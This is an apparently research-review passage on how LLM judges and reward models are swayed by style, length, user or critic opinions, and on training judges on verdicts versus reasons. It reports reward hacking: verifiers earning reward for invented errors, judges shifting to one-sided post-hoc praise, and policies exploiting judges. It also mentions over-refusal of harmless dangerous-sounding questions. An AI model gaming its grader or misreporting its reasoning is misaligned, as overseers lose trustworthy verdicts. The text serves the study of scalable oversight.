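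The reweighting had the side effect of making the model worse on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The bad answer to these questions is a refusal, which is usually short. The researchers traced about two-thirds of the decline to training pairs in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. Length was a misleading cue in most of the benchmark, but on these questions the longer answer was usually better.

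Attempts to remove a preference for length can also overshoot. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on grade-school math problems, pairing an incorrect solution with a correct one that was either about 170 words long or padded to about 480. An older model performed at chance with the normal version but usually chose the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, did worse when the correct solution was padded, sometimes choosing a short wrong solution instead. Length still affected their choices, but in the opposite direction.

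A later benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), tests whether a reward model accounts for the style a user requests. In one example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery fits a request for a precise legal definition, while a chatty one fits a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 68.0 on *RMGAP* and 92.8 on *RM-Bench*. The scores aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks test different things, but a model that resists irrelevant style cues evidently doesn't always favor the style a user requests.

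Researchers can also change the wording of the task without changing what is being judged. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) does this with models that score whether a robot in a recording carried out an instruction. When the instruction switched between describing the action and describing the goal, some general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout, switched their verdicts between failure and success on more than half of the recordings. Models trained specifically to score robots were much more stable. The recordings and any flaws in them stayed the same, so the reversals must come from the wording.

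### Small errors in sound solutions

The opposite experiment keeps the style and most of the content, and adds an error. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reports that LLM verifiers often missed local errors in nearly correct solutions. They were more reliable at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, and were often less accurate at verifying an answer than at solving the same problem. This held for multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems.

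A verifier that misses such errors has low flaw sensitivity, but not necessarily high cue sensitivity. It might accept a nearly correct solution because the solution looks like a good one. It might also accept almost everything, or check each step and fail to see the mistake.

Giving the verifiers a rubric, a list of criteria, improved their accuracy. This suggests that some of the failures came from not knowing what to check, since a rubric doesn't make a model better at mathematics. However, a rubric can reveal part of the answer. If it requires the solution to consider negative values, and the inserted error is a missing negative case, the verifier no longer has to find the error on its own. Comparing a general rubric with one written for the particular problem would show how much of the improvement comes from such hints.

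These tests also need a control in which researchers change a solution without making it wrong. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) keeps an equation fixed and varies the algebraically valid steps used to solve it, to see whether a judge treats the solutions alike. A judge that rejects unusual valid steps as often as false ones is responding to unfamiliarity, even if it does well at catching the inserted errors.

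### Another party's opinion

An overseer often sees someone else's opinion of an answer along with the answer. The opinion may be good evidence, especially if its source is more capable than the overseer. But an overseer that just adopts the opinion hasn't located the error, and its verdict is only as reliable as the source.

Fein and colleagues tested this by adding a user's suggested answer to the prompt. For each of five reward models, they used only questions on which the model had already given the correct option its highest score. When the suggestion was wrong, the models followed it 24% to 63% of the time.

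When the user suggested the right answer, as a control, four of the models chose it 84% to almost 100% of the time. The oldest model chose it only 60% of the time, although it had earlier answered all of these questions correctly. Deference to the user can't explain that drop. Many of its earlier choices were probably lucky guesses that any change to the prompt would have altered. This may also partly explain why it agreed with wrong suggestions 63% of the time.

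The opinion can also come from a second AI system. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution and argued for it, while a critic, free to agree or disagree, gave its own view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline, called consultancy, had no critic. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

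The critic helped in three of the five pairings. Scores rose by 14.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the debater and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and by 15.7 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5. They also rose by 14.0 with two Qwen3.5 models, although a simpler prompt reduced that gain to 7.3. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. The critic made no measurable difference with two gpt-oss models or with a smaller Qwen pair.

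Elasky and colleagues then read samples of the correct verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own checking. In the three pairings that improved, it had done so at least 78% of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking 67% of the time when it had only the solution and 16% when it also had the critic's opening statement. With longer exchanges, its rate fell from 82% to 31%. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 61% to 25% and from 67% to 53%. Each figure on the programming tasks came from only about 40 verdicts, so the last drop could be chance, but the others are too large for that.

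Meanwhile, the accuracy of these two judges stayed about the same. They had largely replaced their own checks with a summary of the critic's opinion, but this didn't show in their scores because the critic was no better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones. If the critic later became worse or began to mislead, the judges' verdicts would probably get worse too.

Judges that do check may still defer to the critic. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared judges' recall, the share of cases they labeled correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. The gpt-oss judge's recall was 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. The larger Qwen judge, which had benefited from debate, had a bigger drop, from 0.88 to 0.47. The researchers think much of debate's benefit probably comes from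 judges rubber-stamping a better classifier.

They also point out that critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, where the judge would do worse anyway. In their experiments, the critic chose which verdict to argue for. A proper manipulation would keep the question and solution fixed and have the critic argue for each verdict in turn.

The update adds mathematics problems, where the proposer's own arguments also had an effect. In all three pairings, the judge did worse after reading those arguments (consultancy) than when it had only the solution. Macro-F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.54 for the larger Qwen judge and from 0.75 to 0.68 for the gpt-oss judge. Adding a critic (debate) brought the gpt-oss judge back to 0.75, which is better than consultancy but no better than the solution alone. The larger Qwen judge reached 0.69 to 0.71 with debate, better than both baselines.

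A researcher commenting on the update objected that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly divided, which could exaggerate the benefit of debate. Elasky and colleagues replied with results measured by plain accuracy, which showed a smaller benefit. The gain for the larger Qwen judge on programming was 7.6 points instead of 14, and the gains for the Gemini and Claude judges were about 11.

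*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) weakened the judge's ability to check for itself by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The debaters were also learning from the judge's verdicts. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed more accurate over training when a critic responded to the first speaker, and more accurate still when the first speaker could reply. The normal judge gained nothing from the reply, which agrees with the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals hardly mattered. The weakened judge's gains are harder to reconcile with their results for weaker judges, which gained little or nothing from a critic on programming. A capable model with little room to reason may differ from a less capable model, and training may also have taught the debaters to write arguments that the weakened judge could follow.

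### Artificial cues and planted errors

A sentence stating that an answer dates from 1950 is an unusually blunt cue. The template for the label experiments puts it at the end of the prompt, and a model may treat its presence as a hint that it matters. Real judging prompts rarely contain anything like it. The experiments therefore show that cues can sway a judge, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

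That also depends on how common the cue is. A label that reverses 30% of verdicts where it appears, but appears in only 2% of comparisons, changes 0.6% of all verdicts. A slight preference for bulleted lists that reverses 5% of verdicts where the answers differ in their use of lists changes 1% of all verdicts if they differ in one comparison in five. In reinforcement learning, answers drift toward whatever raises the score, so the size of the effect matters more than how common the cue is at the start.

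Natural cues can be difficult to add or remove. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verifiers helped less when their own solutions resembled the solver's, and concluded that they tend to accept solutions like the ones they would have written. Changing a label can't alter that resemblance, and rewriting a solution to reduce it would also change the wording, the method and perhaps the difficulty. Even in *RM-Bench*, concise chat answers average 40 tokens (word fragments) and detailed ones more than 350, so shortening an answer must remove content as well as style, possibly including some of the evidence that it is wrong.

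Planting errors in an answer can also change its length. To produce wrong chat answers for *RM-Bench*, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o add factual errors to correct ones. The detailed wrong answers were about 16% longer than the right ones (406 tokens versus 351 in plain text), so a model that preferred shorter answers might do better than chance on these chat comparisons even when the styles match. The correct and incorrect mathematics answers are ordinary attempts by the same model, and their average lengths differ by less than 1%.

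A judge can also catch an error planted in a chain of reasoning without checking the faulty step. If someone changes 3 + 4 = 7 to 3 + 4 = 6 and leaves the next line alone, that line still uses 7, and a judge can notice the contradiction without doing the sum. If the wrong value carries through to the end, the final answer changes, and a judge can reject the solution by solving the problem itself. Zhou and colleagues found in *Variation in Verification* that weak models' errors are easier to detect than strong models', so clumsy planted errors may make a judge look more sensitive to flaws than it would be in practice.

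Researchers can check for some of these traces before they test any judge. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trains simple classifiers to tell its good answers from its bad ones using only style, such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of 150 common function words. If such a classifier does much better than chance, a judge could do the same without reading for content. The paper also uses a model to paraphrase every answer, then checks whether the reward models still prefer the same answers. Paraphrasing should remove accidental traces in the wording and leave the flaw in place, although a model that paraphrases a wrong answer may sometimes correct it.

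## Training on verdicts alone and training on reasons

Changing the cues in a trained judge's input can show what the judge relies on, but not how it came to rely on it. Training experiments can help explain that. Researchers can train the same model twice, rewarding only correct verdicts in one run and also rewarding good reasons in the other, then compare the results.

In most of these experiments, a judge reads two answers, writes its reasons and gives a verdict. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that if the reward depends only on the verdict, two judges that are equally likely to choose correctly earn the same average reward, however much their reasons differ.

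In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the judge writes several judgments of the same pair, and the method compares each judgment's reward with the group's average. Training makes every word of an above-average judgment more likely, including the reasons. Suppose six of eight judgments choose correctly, four after finding the flaw in the weaker answer and two after praising the better answer's layout. If a correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.75, and all six correct judgments are 0.25 above it. Training then reinforces the praise for layout as strongly as the discovery of the flaw.

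Training on verdicts alone does not necessarily make the reasons worse, though. If finding the flaw leads to a correct verdict more often than praising the layout does, judgments that find it will receive more reward over many pairs. The reasons can get worse only to the extent that an easier way of reaching the verdict works about as well.

### Full reward for invented errors

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a verifier that could earn full reward for false reasons. It read a proof, listed any problems and gave a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. If the verifier's score is s′ and the expert's is s, the first reward was

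R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

R_format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 if not. A verifier that gave a fatally flawed proof a score of 0 would earn the full reward even if it had invented every problem on its list.

To prevent this, the team had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a meta-verifier to predict the grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade, R_meta, became a third factor in the reward:

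R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Invented problems should now reduce the whole reward to 0. Reporting only a trivial slip in a fatally flawed proof should also lose credit, because the slip doesn't justify giving the proof a score of 0.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores were as accurate as before. Reasons can therefore improve without verdicts improving. How much they improved is less certain, because the meta-verifier that graded the analyses had also supplied the reward, so the verifier may have partly learned to write what this grader accepts. The comparison also starts after the verdict-only training, so it doesn't show whether that training had made the reasons worse. The starting average of 0.85 suggests that the verifier had not used the loophole much.

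Shao and colleagues then used meta-verification to label new proofs automatically, reasoning that checking a reported error is easier than finding one. The verifier analyzes each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks the analyses that report problems. If it confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1. This method replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but if every analysis misses an error, the flawed proof enters the training data labeled as sound.

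The verifier also supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. That model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Shao and colleagues did not train a second such model without meta-verification, so these results don't show how much the better reasons contributed.

### Verdict-only training and worse reasons

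Wang and colleagues, who devised the rationale consistency measure, made the more direct comparison. They trained judges from two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 and varied only the reward. One version earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The other earned that reward multiplied by a score for how well its reasons matched the experts' points.

That score takes account of order. If the experts made H points, it is

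(1/H) × Σ P(k),

where the sum covers each position k in the judge's list with a matching reason, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match. If the experts made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the two matching reasons come fourth and fifth, it is only 0.16. The judge therefore loses credit for putting false or irrelevant reasons first, which rationale consistency itself doesn't penalize. False reasons at the end of the list still cost nothing.

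In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on two other judges. They measured the share of correct verdicts whose reasons missed the deciding factor in a reference explanation. The table shows both sets of results.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 (Wang and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
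| Rationale consistency, creative writing (Wang and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing (Wang and colleagues) | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons, Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3 (Lai and colleagues) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons, Qwen3-8B on HelpSteer3 (Lai and colleagues) | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |

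In Wang and colleagues' experiment, both versions earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, so monitoring only verdicts would have shown no difference. The most striking change was a rise in one-sided praise, and reasons that mentioned only style also became more common. Wang and colleagues think the judge dropped checks that took effort and earned little reward, and that it often picks the winner first and then praises it.

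This could mean that the judge learned a shortcut, or that it still examined the answers as well as before but stopped writing careful reasons because training didn't reward them. Swapping the style of the answers would show whether the verdict-only judge had come to depend more on style. Wang and colleagues tested both judges on *RM-Bench*, which makes such swaps, but their published averages combine comparisons where style favors the right answer with those where it favors the wrong one.

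Part of the improvement with the combined reward is to be expected, since the judge was trained on expert lists of the same kind. On creative writing, which the training data did not target, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. The combined reward mainly prevented a decline there and taught the judge little that carried over.

The decline is also not universal. For Qwen3-14B, verdict-only training raised the share of mismatched reasons by 7 to 9 percentage points on all three test sets that Lai and colleagues used. For Qwen3-8B, the share changed by at most about two points in either direction. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations and judged the matches. When it was itself tested as a judge, it had by far the lowest share of mismatches on HelpSteer3, 5.6%. The measure probably favours judges that reason as Gemini does. This is a particular concern for the gains in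 the last column, because Gemini's explanations also guided the training that produced them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), by a separate team at Alibaba, compared a judge trained only on verdicts with one also rewarded for matching human critiques. The verdict-only judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, and the other used 4,436. Words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" were more frequent in the first judge's critiques, and "incorrect" and "unusable" in the second's. Without the same count for the untrained model, these figures can't show whether verdict-only training narrowed the vocabulary or the extra reward widened it.

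### Why rewarding only the reasons fails

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge only for matching the experts' reasons. The judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, though the researchers give no figures. This can happen because a reasons-only reward, like a verdict-only reward, leaves part of the judge's output unconstrained, here the verdict. Experts' lists can include faults in both answers, as with the advertisements for Tips, so a judge could reproduce the whole list and then choose either answer.

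For this reason, researchers usually give credit for reasons only when the verdict is correct, but they combine the two scores in different ways. Wang and colleagues multiply them, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing, the same as a wrong verdict. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds them, so a correct verdict earns 1 + λq, where q measures the quality of the reasons and λ sets its weight, and a wrong verdict earns 0. This rule favours better reasons among correct verdicts, but a lucky guess still earns 1.

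*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tests the effect of rewarding a judge's reasons even when its verdict is wrong. Average accuracy across seven test sets was 62.8% with this reward, 63.4% when credit for reasons required a correct verdict, and 61.6% when only the verdict was rewarded. (The paper lists the 63.4% figure as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) Requiring a correct verdict therefore raised average accuracy by only about half a point, and it lowered accuracy on two of the seven sets. The stronger evidence for the requirement is that without it, the match between the judge's critiques and human ones stalled or declined late in training.

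The same team found that when the judge could earn the extra reward for its reasons only on comparisons with human critiques, it did worse than when it was rewarded for verdicts alone. The team then trained a second model on the human critiques to estimate the missing rewards. Li and colleagues do something similar, using 12,000 comparisons with human critiques to help supervise another 48,000 without them.

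### Two rewards for checking proofs

Kong and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training two versions of Intern-S2-Preview-35B to check advanced mathematical proofs. They based one version's reward on its verdict alone and the other's on the grade that the benchmark's meta-verifier gave its whole analysis.

| | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
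| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 63.9% |
| Verdict reward only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.1% |

Verdict-only training accounts for most of the rise in correct rejections, from 51.6% to 67.3%. But much of that rise came from the verifier becoming stricter in general, since it also rejected more valid proofs. Measured by the average of the correct rejection and correct acceptance rates, which accounts for this strictness, verdict-only training produced about half of the total improvement.

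The test used only 94 proofs, so the difference between 67.3% and 72.1% amounts to fewer than five proofs and could easily be chance. The scores also cover only verdicts, so they don't show whether the second verifier's reasons were better. Changes to the training data had larger effects than the choice of reward. Adding more difficult annotated proofs and then repaired ones, to balance the many flawed proofs, brought the two rates to 81.4% and 77.0%.

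### When verdict-only training improves step checking

The debate over these two kinds of training began with models that solve problems. Outcome supervision rewards a correct final answer, and process supervision rewards each sound step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) reported that the two led to similar final-answer accuracy on grade-school problems. Getting sound steps as well required process feedback or a reward model that approximated it, but a reward model trained only on final answers also learned to approximate step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used harder problems and reported that a reward model trained on human step labels chose correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers.

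A result from September 2026 challenges the view that training on verdicts alone produces poor checkers. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model reason in writing about a solution, label every step as right or wrong, and then say whether the final answer was correct. The model earned 1 if this verdict was right and 0 if not, regardless of its step labels. The training set for mathematics contained just 3,200 solutions.

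The table shows scores for two versions of Qwen3-4B before and after training. The Thinking version reasons at greater length. The agent score is the accuracy at naming the first wrong step on *AgentProcessBench*.

| | *ProcessBench* F1 | Agent first-error accuracy | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 → 77.7 | 42.5 → 45.0 | 71.6 → 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 → 85.2 | 43.7 → 49.1 | 72.8 → 73.3 |

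The trained Thinking model outscored Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model 18 times its size that was trained on step labels. Training on verdicts alone also raised *ProcessBench* scores for models from several other families. These results are strong evidence that rewarding verdicts can improve a model's ability to locate errors, at least in mathematics.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from solving the problems better. After training, the Instruct model scored the same on one competition test and slightly worse on another. When Fan and colleagues instead trained it to solve problems, its *ProcessBench* score fell by a point. The trained model's explanations were also fairly good. In a sample of 60 solutions, two annotators with doctoral-level training found that it had located the first error in 47 and explained it correctly in 38 of those. They did not grade the untrained model,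 so it is unclear whether training improved the explanations.

The last column of the table is puzzling because the Thinking model's *ProcessBench* score rose by 25 points, while its accuracy at choosing among eight solutions rose by only half a point. That accuracy could have risen further, since at least one of the eight was correct 78.1% of the time. Perhaps the untrained model already detected many of the errors, and training mainly taught it to name them.

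Fan and colleagues back their result with a theoretical argument. Let D be the correct verdict, Y the correct step labels, Z the model's written reasoning and R its internal representation of the solution before it starts writing. If the final verdict is wrong with probability p, they prove that

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(p) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about the steps. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty about the verdict before the model starts writing, the second is the uncertainty associated with the remaining errors, and the third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain even for someone who knew which steps were right.

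Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally common and look alike at first reading, and the step labels settle the verdict. The first term is then 1 bit and the last is 0. If a model's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, its reasoning must add at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If surface cues alone allowed 85% accuracy, the first term would be about 0.61 bits and the minimum would fall to 0.14 bits. So the bound describes well how surface cues reduce the need for checking.

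The proof doesn't explain why the model located errors. When the step labels determine the verdict, anything that reveals the verdict also gives some information about the steps. Reasoning that consisted only of "this solution is wrong" would satisfy the inequality without indicating where the error is, so the evidence for better localization is the *ProcessBench* result.

The argument suggests that verdict-only training should fail to improve step checking if cues already predict the verdict, if training doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, or if the steps don't determine whether the task succeeds. Fan and colleagues add that for this training to help, the model must already be able to check steps in writing.

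Fan and colleagues found smaller gains for agents, where a run can fail because the agent never took a necessary action, even though no single step is clearly wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verdict accuracy on mathematics rose quickly, while the *ProcessBench* score peaked early and then fell. They suspect the model learned a shortcut for predicting whether the solution was wrong. A version of the same model that had already learned long step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures.

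Training improved Qwen3-4B-Instruct's step checking by 0.7 points when the model was told to output only labels, compared with 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning. The labels-only model's verdicts got worse, so it had failed to learn anything useful, even a shortcut to the right verdict. Its outputs hardly varied between attempts, which left GRPO with little to compare.

### What could reconcile the findings

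One proposed explanation is that a judge choosing between two answers can easily be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* contrasts this with solving a mathematics problem, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number. But the number of options can't be the whole explanation, because the verifiers trained by Fan and colleagues also had only two possible verdicts, and they improved.

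A more promising difference is how much careful checking improves verdict accuracy. Suppose following cues gives the right verdict in 75% of comparisons and careful checking in 78%. Checking then raises the average reward by only 0.03. If the figures for another task are 60% and 90%, checking raises the average reward by 0.30, so the incentive to check is ten times as strong.

The published results fit this pattern fairly well. On HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's reasons failed to match the reference in 5.6% of its correct verdicts, compared with 44.8% for a small Qwen model, yet their verdict accuracies were 78.1% and 72.8%. Much better reasoning made little difference to the verdicts, perhaps partly because the human preferences are themselves debatable. Verdict-only training raised accuracy on this set by 1.4 points for one model and not at all for the other. In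 the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the Instruct model's verdict accuracy rose by 17.6 points, so it had much more to learn from the reward.

Neither the task nor this incentive explains every case. Qwen3-8B's reasons held steady on HelpSteer3 although its verdicts did not improve, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got worse at checking steps in mathematics. Whether a model already tends to check steps also seems to matter. None of these experiments varied how well surface cues predicted the correct verdict, so their role is still an inference.

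The length of the written reasoning may matter for a similar reason. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote about 1,800 tokens per solution when asked to reason, which gave training many different attempts at checking to reinforce or discourage. Fan and colleagues recommend stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter, a sign that the model may be dropping its checks. But writing reasons is not enough, because the judges whose reasons deteriorated also wrote them. Requiring a label for every step may help, because the model then has to judge each one, whereas a judge asked for reasons can fill a list with praise.

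The studies also measured different things. Fan and colleagues checked whether the model identified the first wrong step, and Wang and colleagues counted how many of the experts' points the judge made. A judge could improve on the first measure and get worse on the second, for example by finding the decisive error but no longer reporting minor ones.

### Do better reasons help in use?

Training on reasons left the judge's choices unchanged in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, as would be expected if reasons matter only for the reader. On two benchmarks of difficult comparisons, however, judges trained on reasons chose correctly more often. *JudgeBench* covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The table gives accuracy when the reward covers only the verdict, then accuracy when it also covers the reasons.

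| Judge | *RM-Bench* | *JudgeBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (Wang and colleagues) | 83.6 → 86.7 | 70.0 → 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Wang and colleagues) | 84.9 → 87.1 | 75.7 → 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Sun and colleagues) | 63.3 → 67.0 | 39.1 → 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B (Sun and colleagues) | 73.5 → 76.2 | 48.3 → 52.0 |

Recchia and colleagues predict that an overseer able to name errors will generalize better, and the judges trained by Wang and colleagues come close to testing this. The two versions earned almost the same reward for their verdicts in training, but one gave better reasons, and it did considerably better on the harder test. This supports the prediction, but the experts' points also gave that version more information about each comparison, so it may simply have learned more about what makes an answer good. Training the verdict-only judge on additional comparisons would help separate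 these explanations.

Sun and colleagues used no expert explanations. They had language models assess whether a judge's reasons were true of the answers, covered the important differences and supported the verdict. When all the sampled judgments of a pair of answers reached the correct verdict, they trained the judge to prefer the judgment with the best reasons to the one with the worst, so the difference in quality came from the reasons. The gains of about three to four points are smaller, but harder to attribute to extra information from experts. But the verdict-only version may have had fewer training examples, because it could not learn a preference from a group whose verdicts were all correct.

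Better reasons also helped judges choose among solutions. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 77.1% of a set of programming problems in a single attempt. When a judge picked one of eight attempts, the figure fell to 75.0% with the verdict-only judge and rose to 86.0% with the judge trained on reasons. The difference was much smaller on mathematics problems, at 66.0% with the verdict-only judge and 67.6% with the judge trained on reasons.

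The hardest test of a judge is to train another model with its verdicts as the reward. Wang and colleagues did this with their two 30-billion-parameter judges and scored the resulting models on Arena Hard v2, a set of demanding user requests. On creative writing, the score rose from 41.1 before this training to 62.0 with the verdict-only judge and 69.1 with the judge trained on reasons. On the other difficult prompts, it rose from 12.6 to 19.1 and 21.2, respectively.

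The seven-point difference on creative writing is well outside the reported margins of error, while the margins for the other prompts overlap. The reported margins may not cover the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative requests often include requirements, such as word limits, that a judge must check. The verdict-only judge still produced about three-quarters of the improvement on creative writing, so a judge with poor reasons can be useful for training.

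LLM judges usually score Arena Hard v2, so a model may do well because the judge used to train it and the judge scoring it share biases. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* therefore uses four different judges in its comparison. On average, answers from the model trained with the reasons-based judge won 52.3% of the time, and those from the model trained with the verdict-only judge won 39.4%. All four judges preferred the first model, by margins of about 5 to 23 points. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result.

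Lai and colleagues report a larger difference between two existing judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Their verdict accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks, but RRM-32B's reasons were mismatched much more often (59.0% of correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B). When each judge supplied the reward for training Qwen3-8B, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B continued to improve on separate tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

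Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to RRM-32B's unsound reasons. Two judges are too few to establish that, especially since they also differ in size and training. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the model being trained, and Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch in base models can undermine this kind of training even when the reward model is accurate. The comparisons that start from one judge and change only its reward are better evidence that the reasons matter.

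Verdict accuracy did not predict the outcome, which agrees with more recent work. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to whether a model trained against that judge would learn to exploit it.
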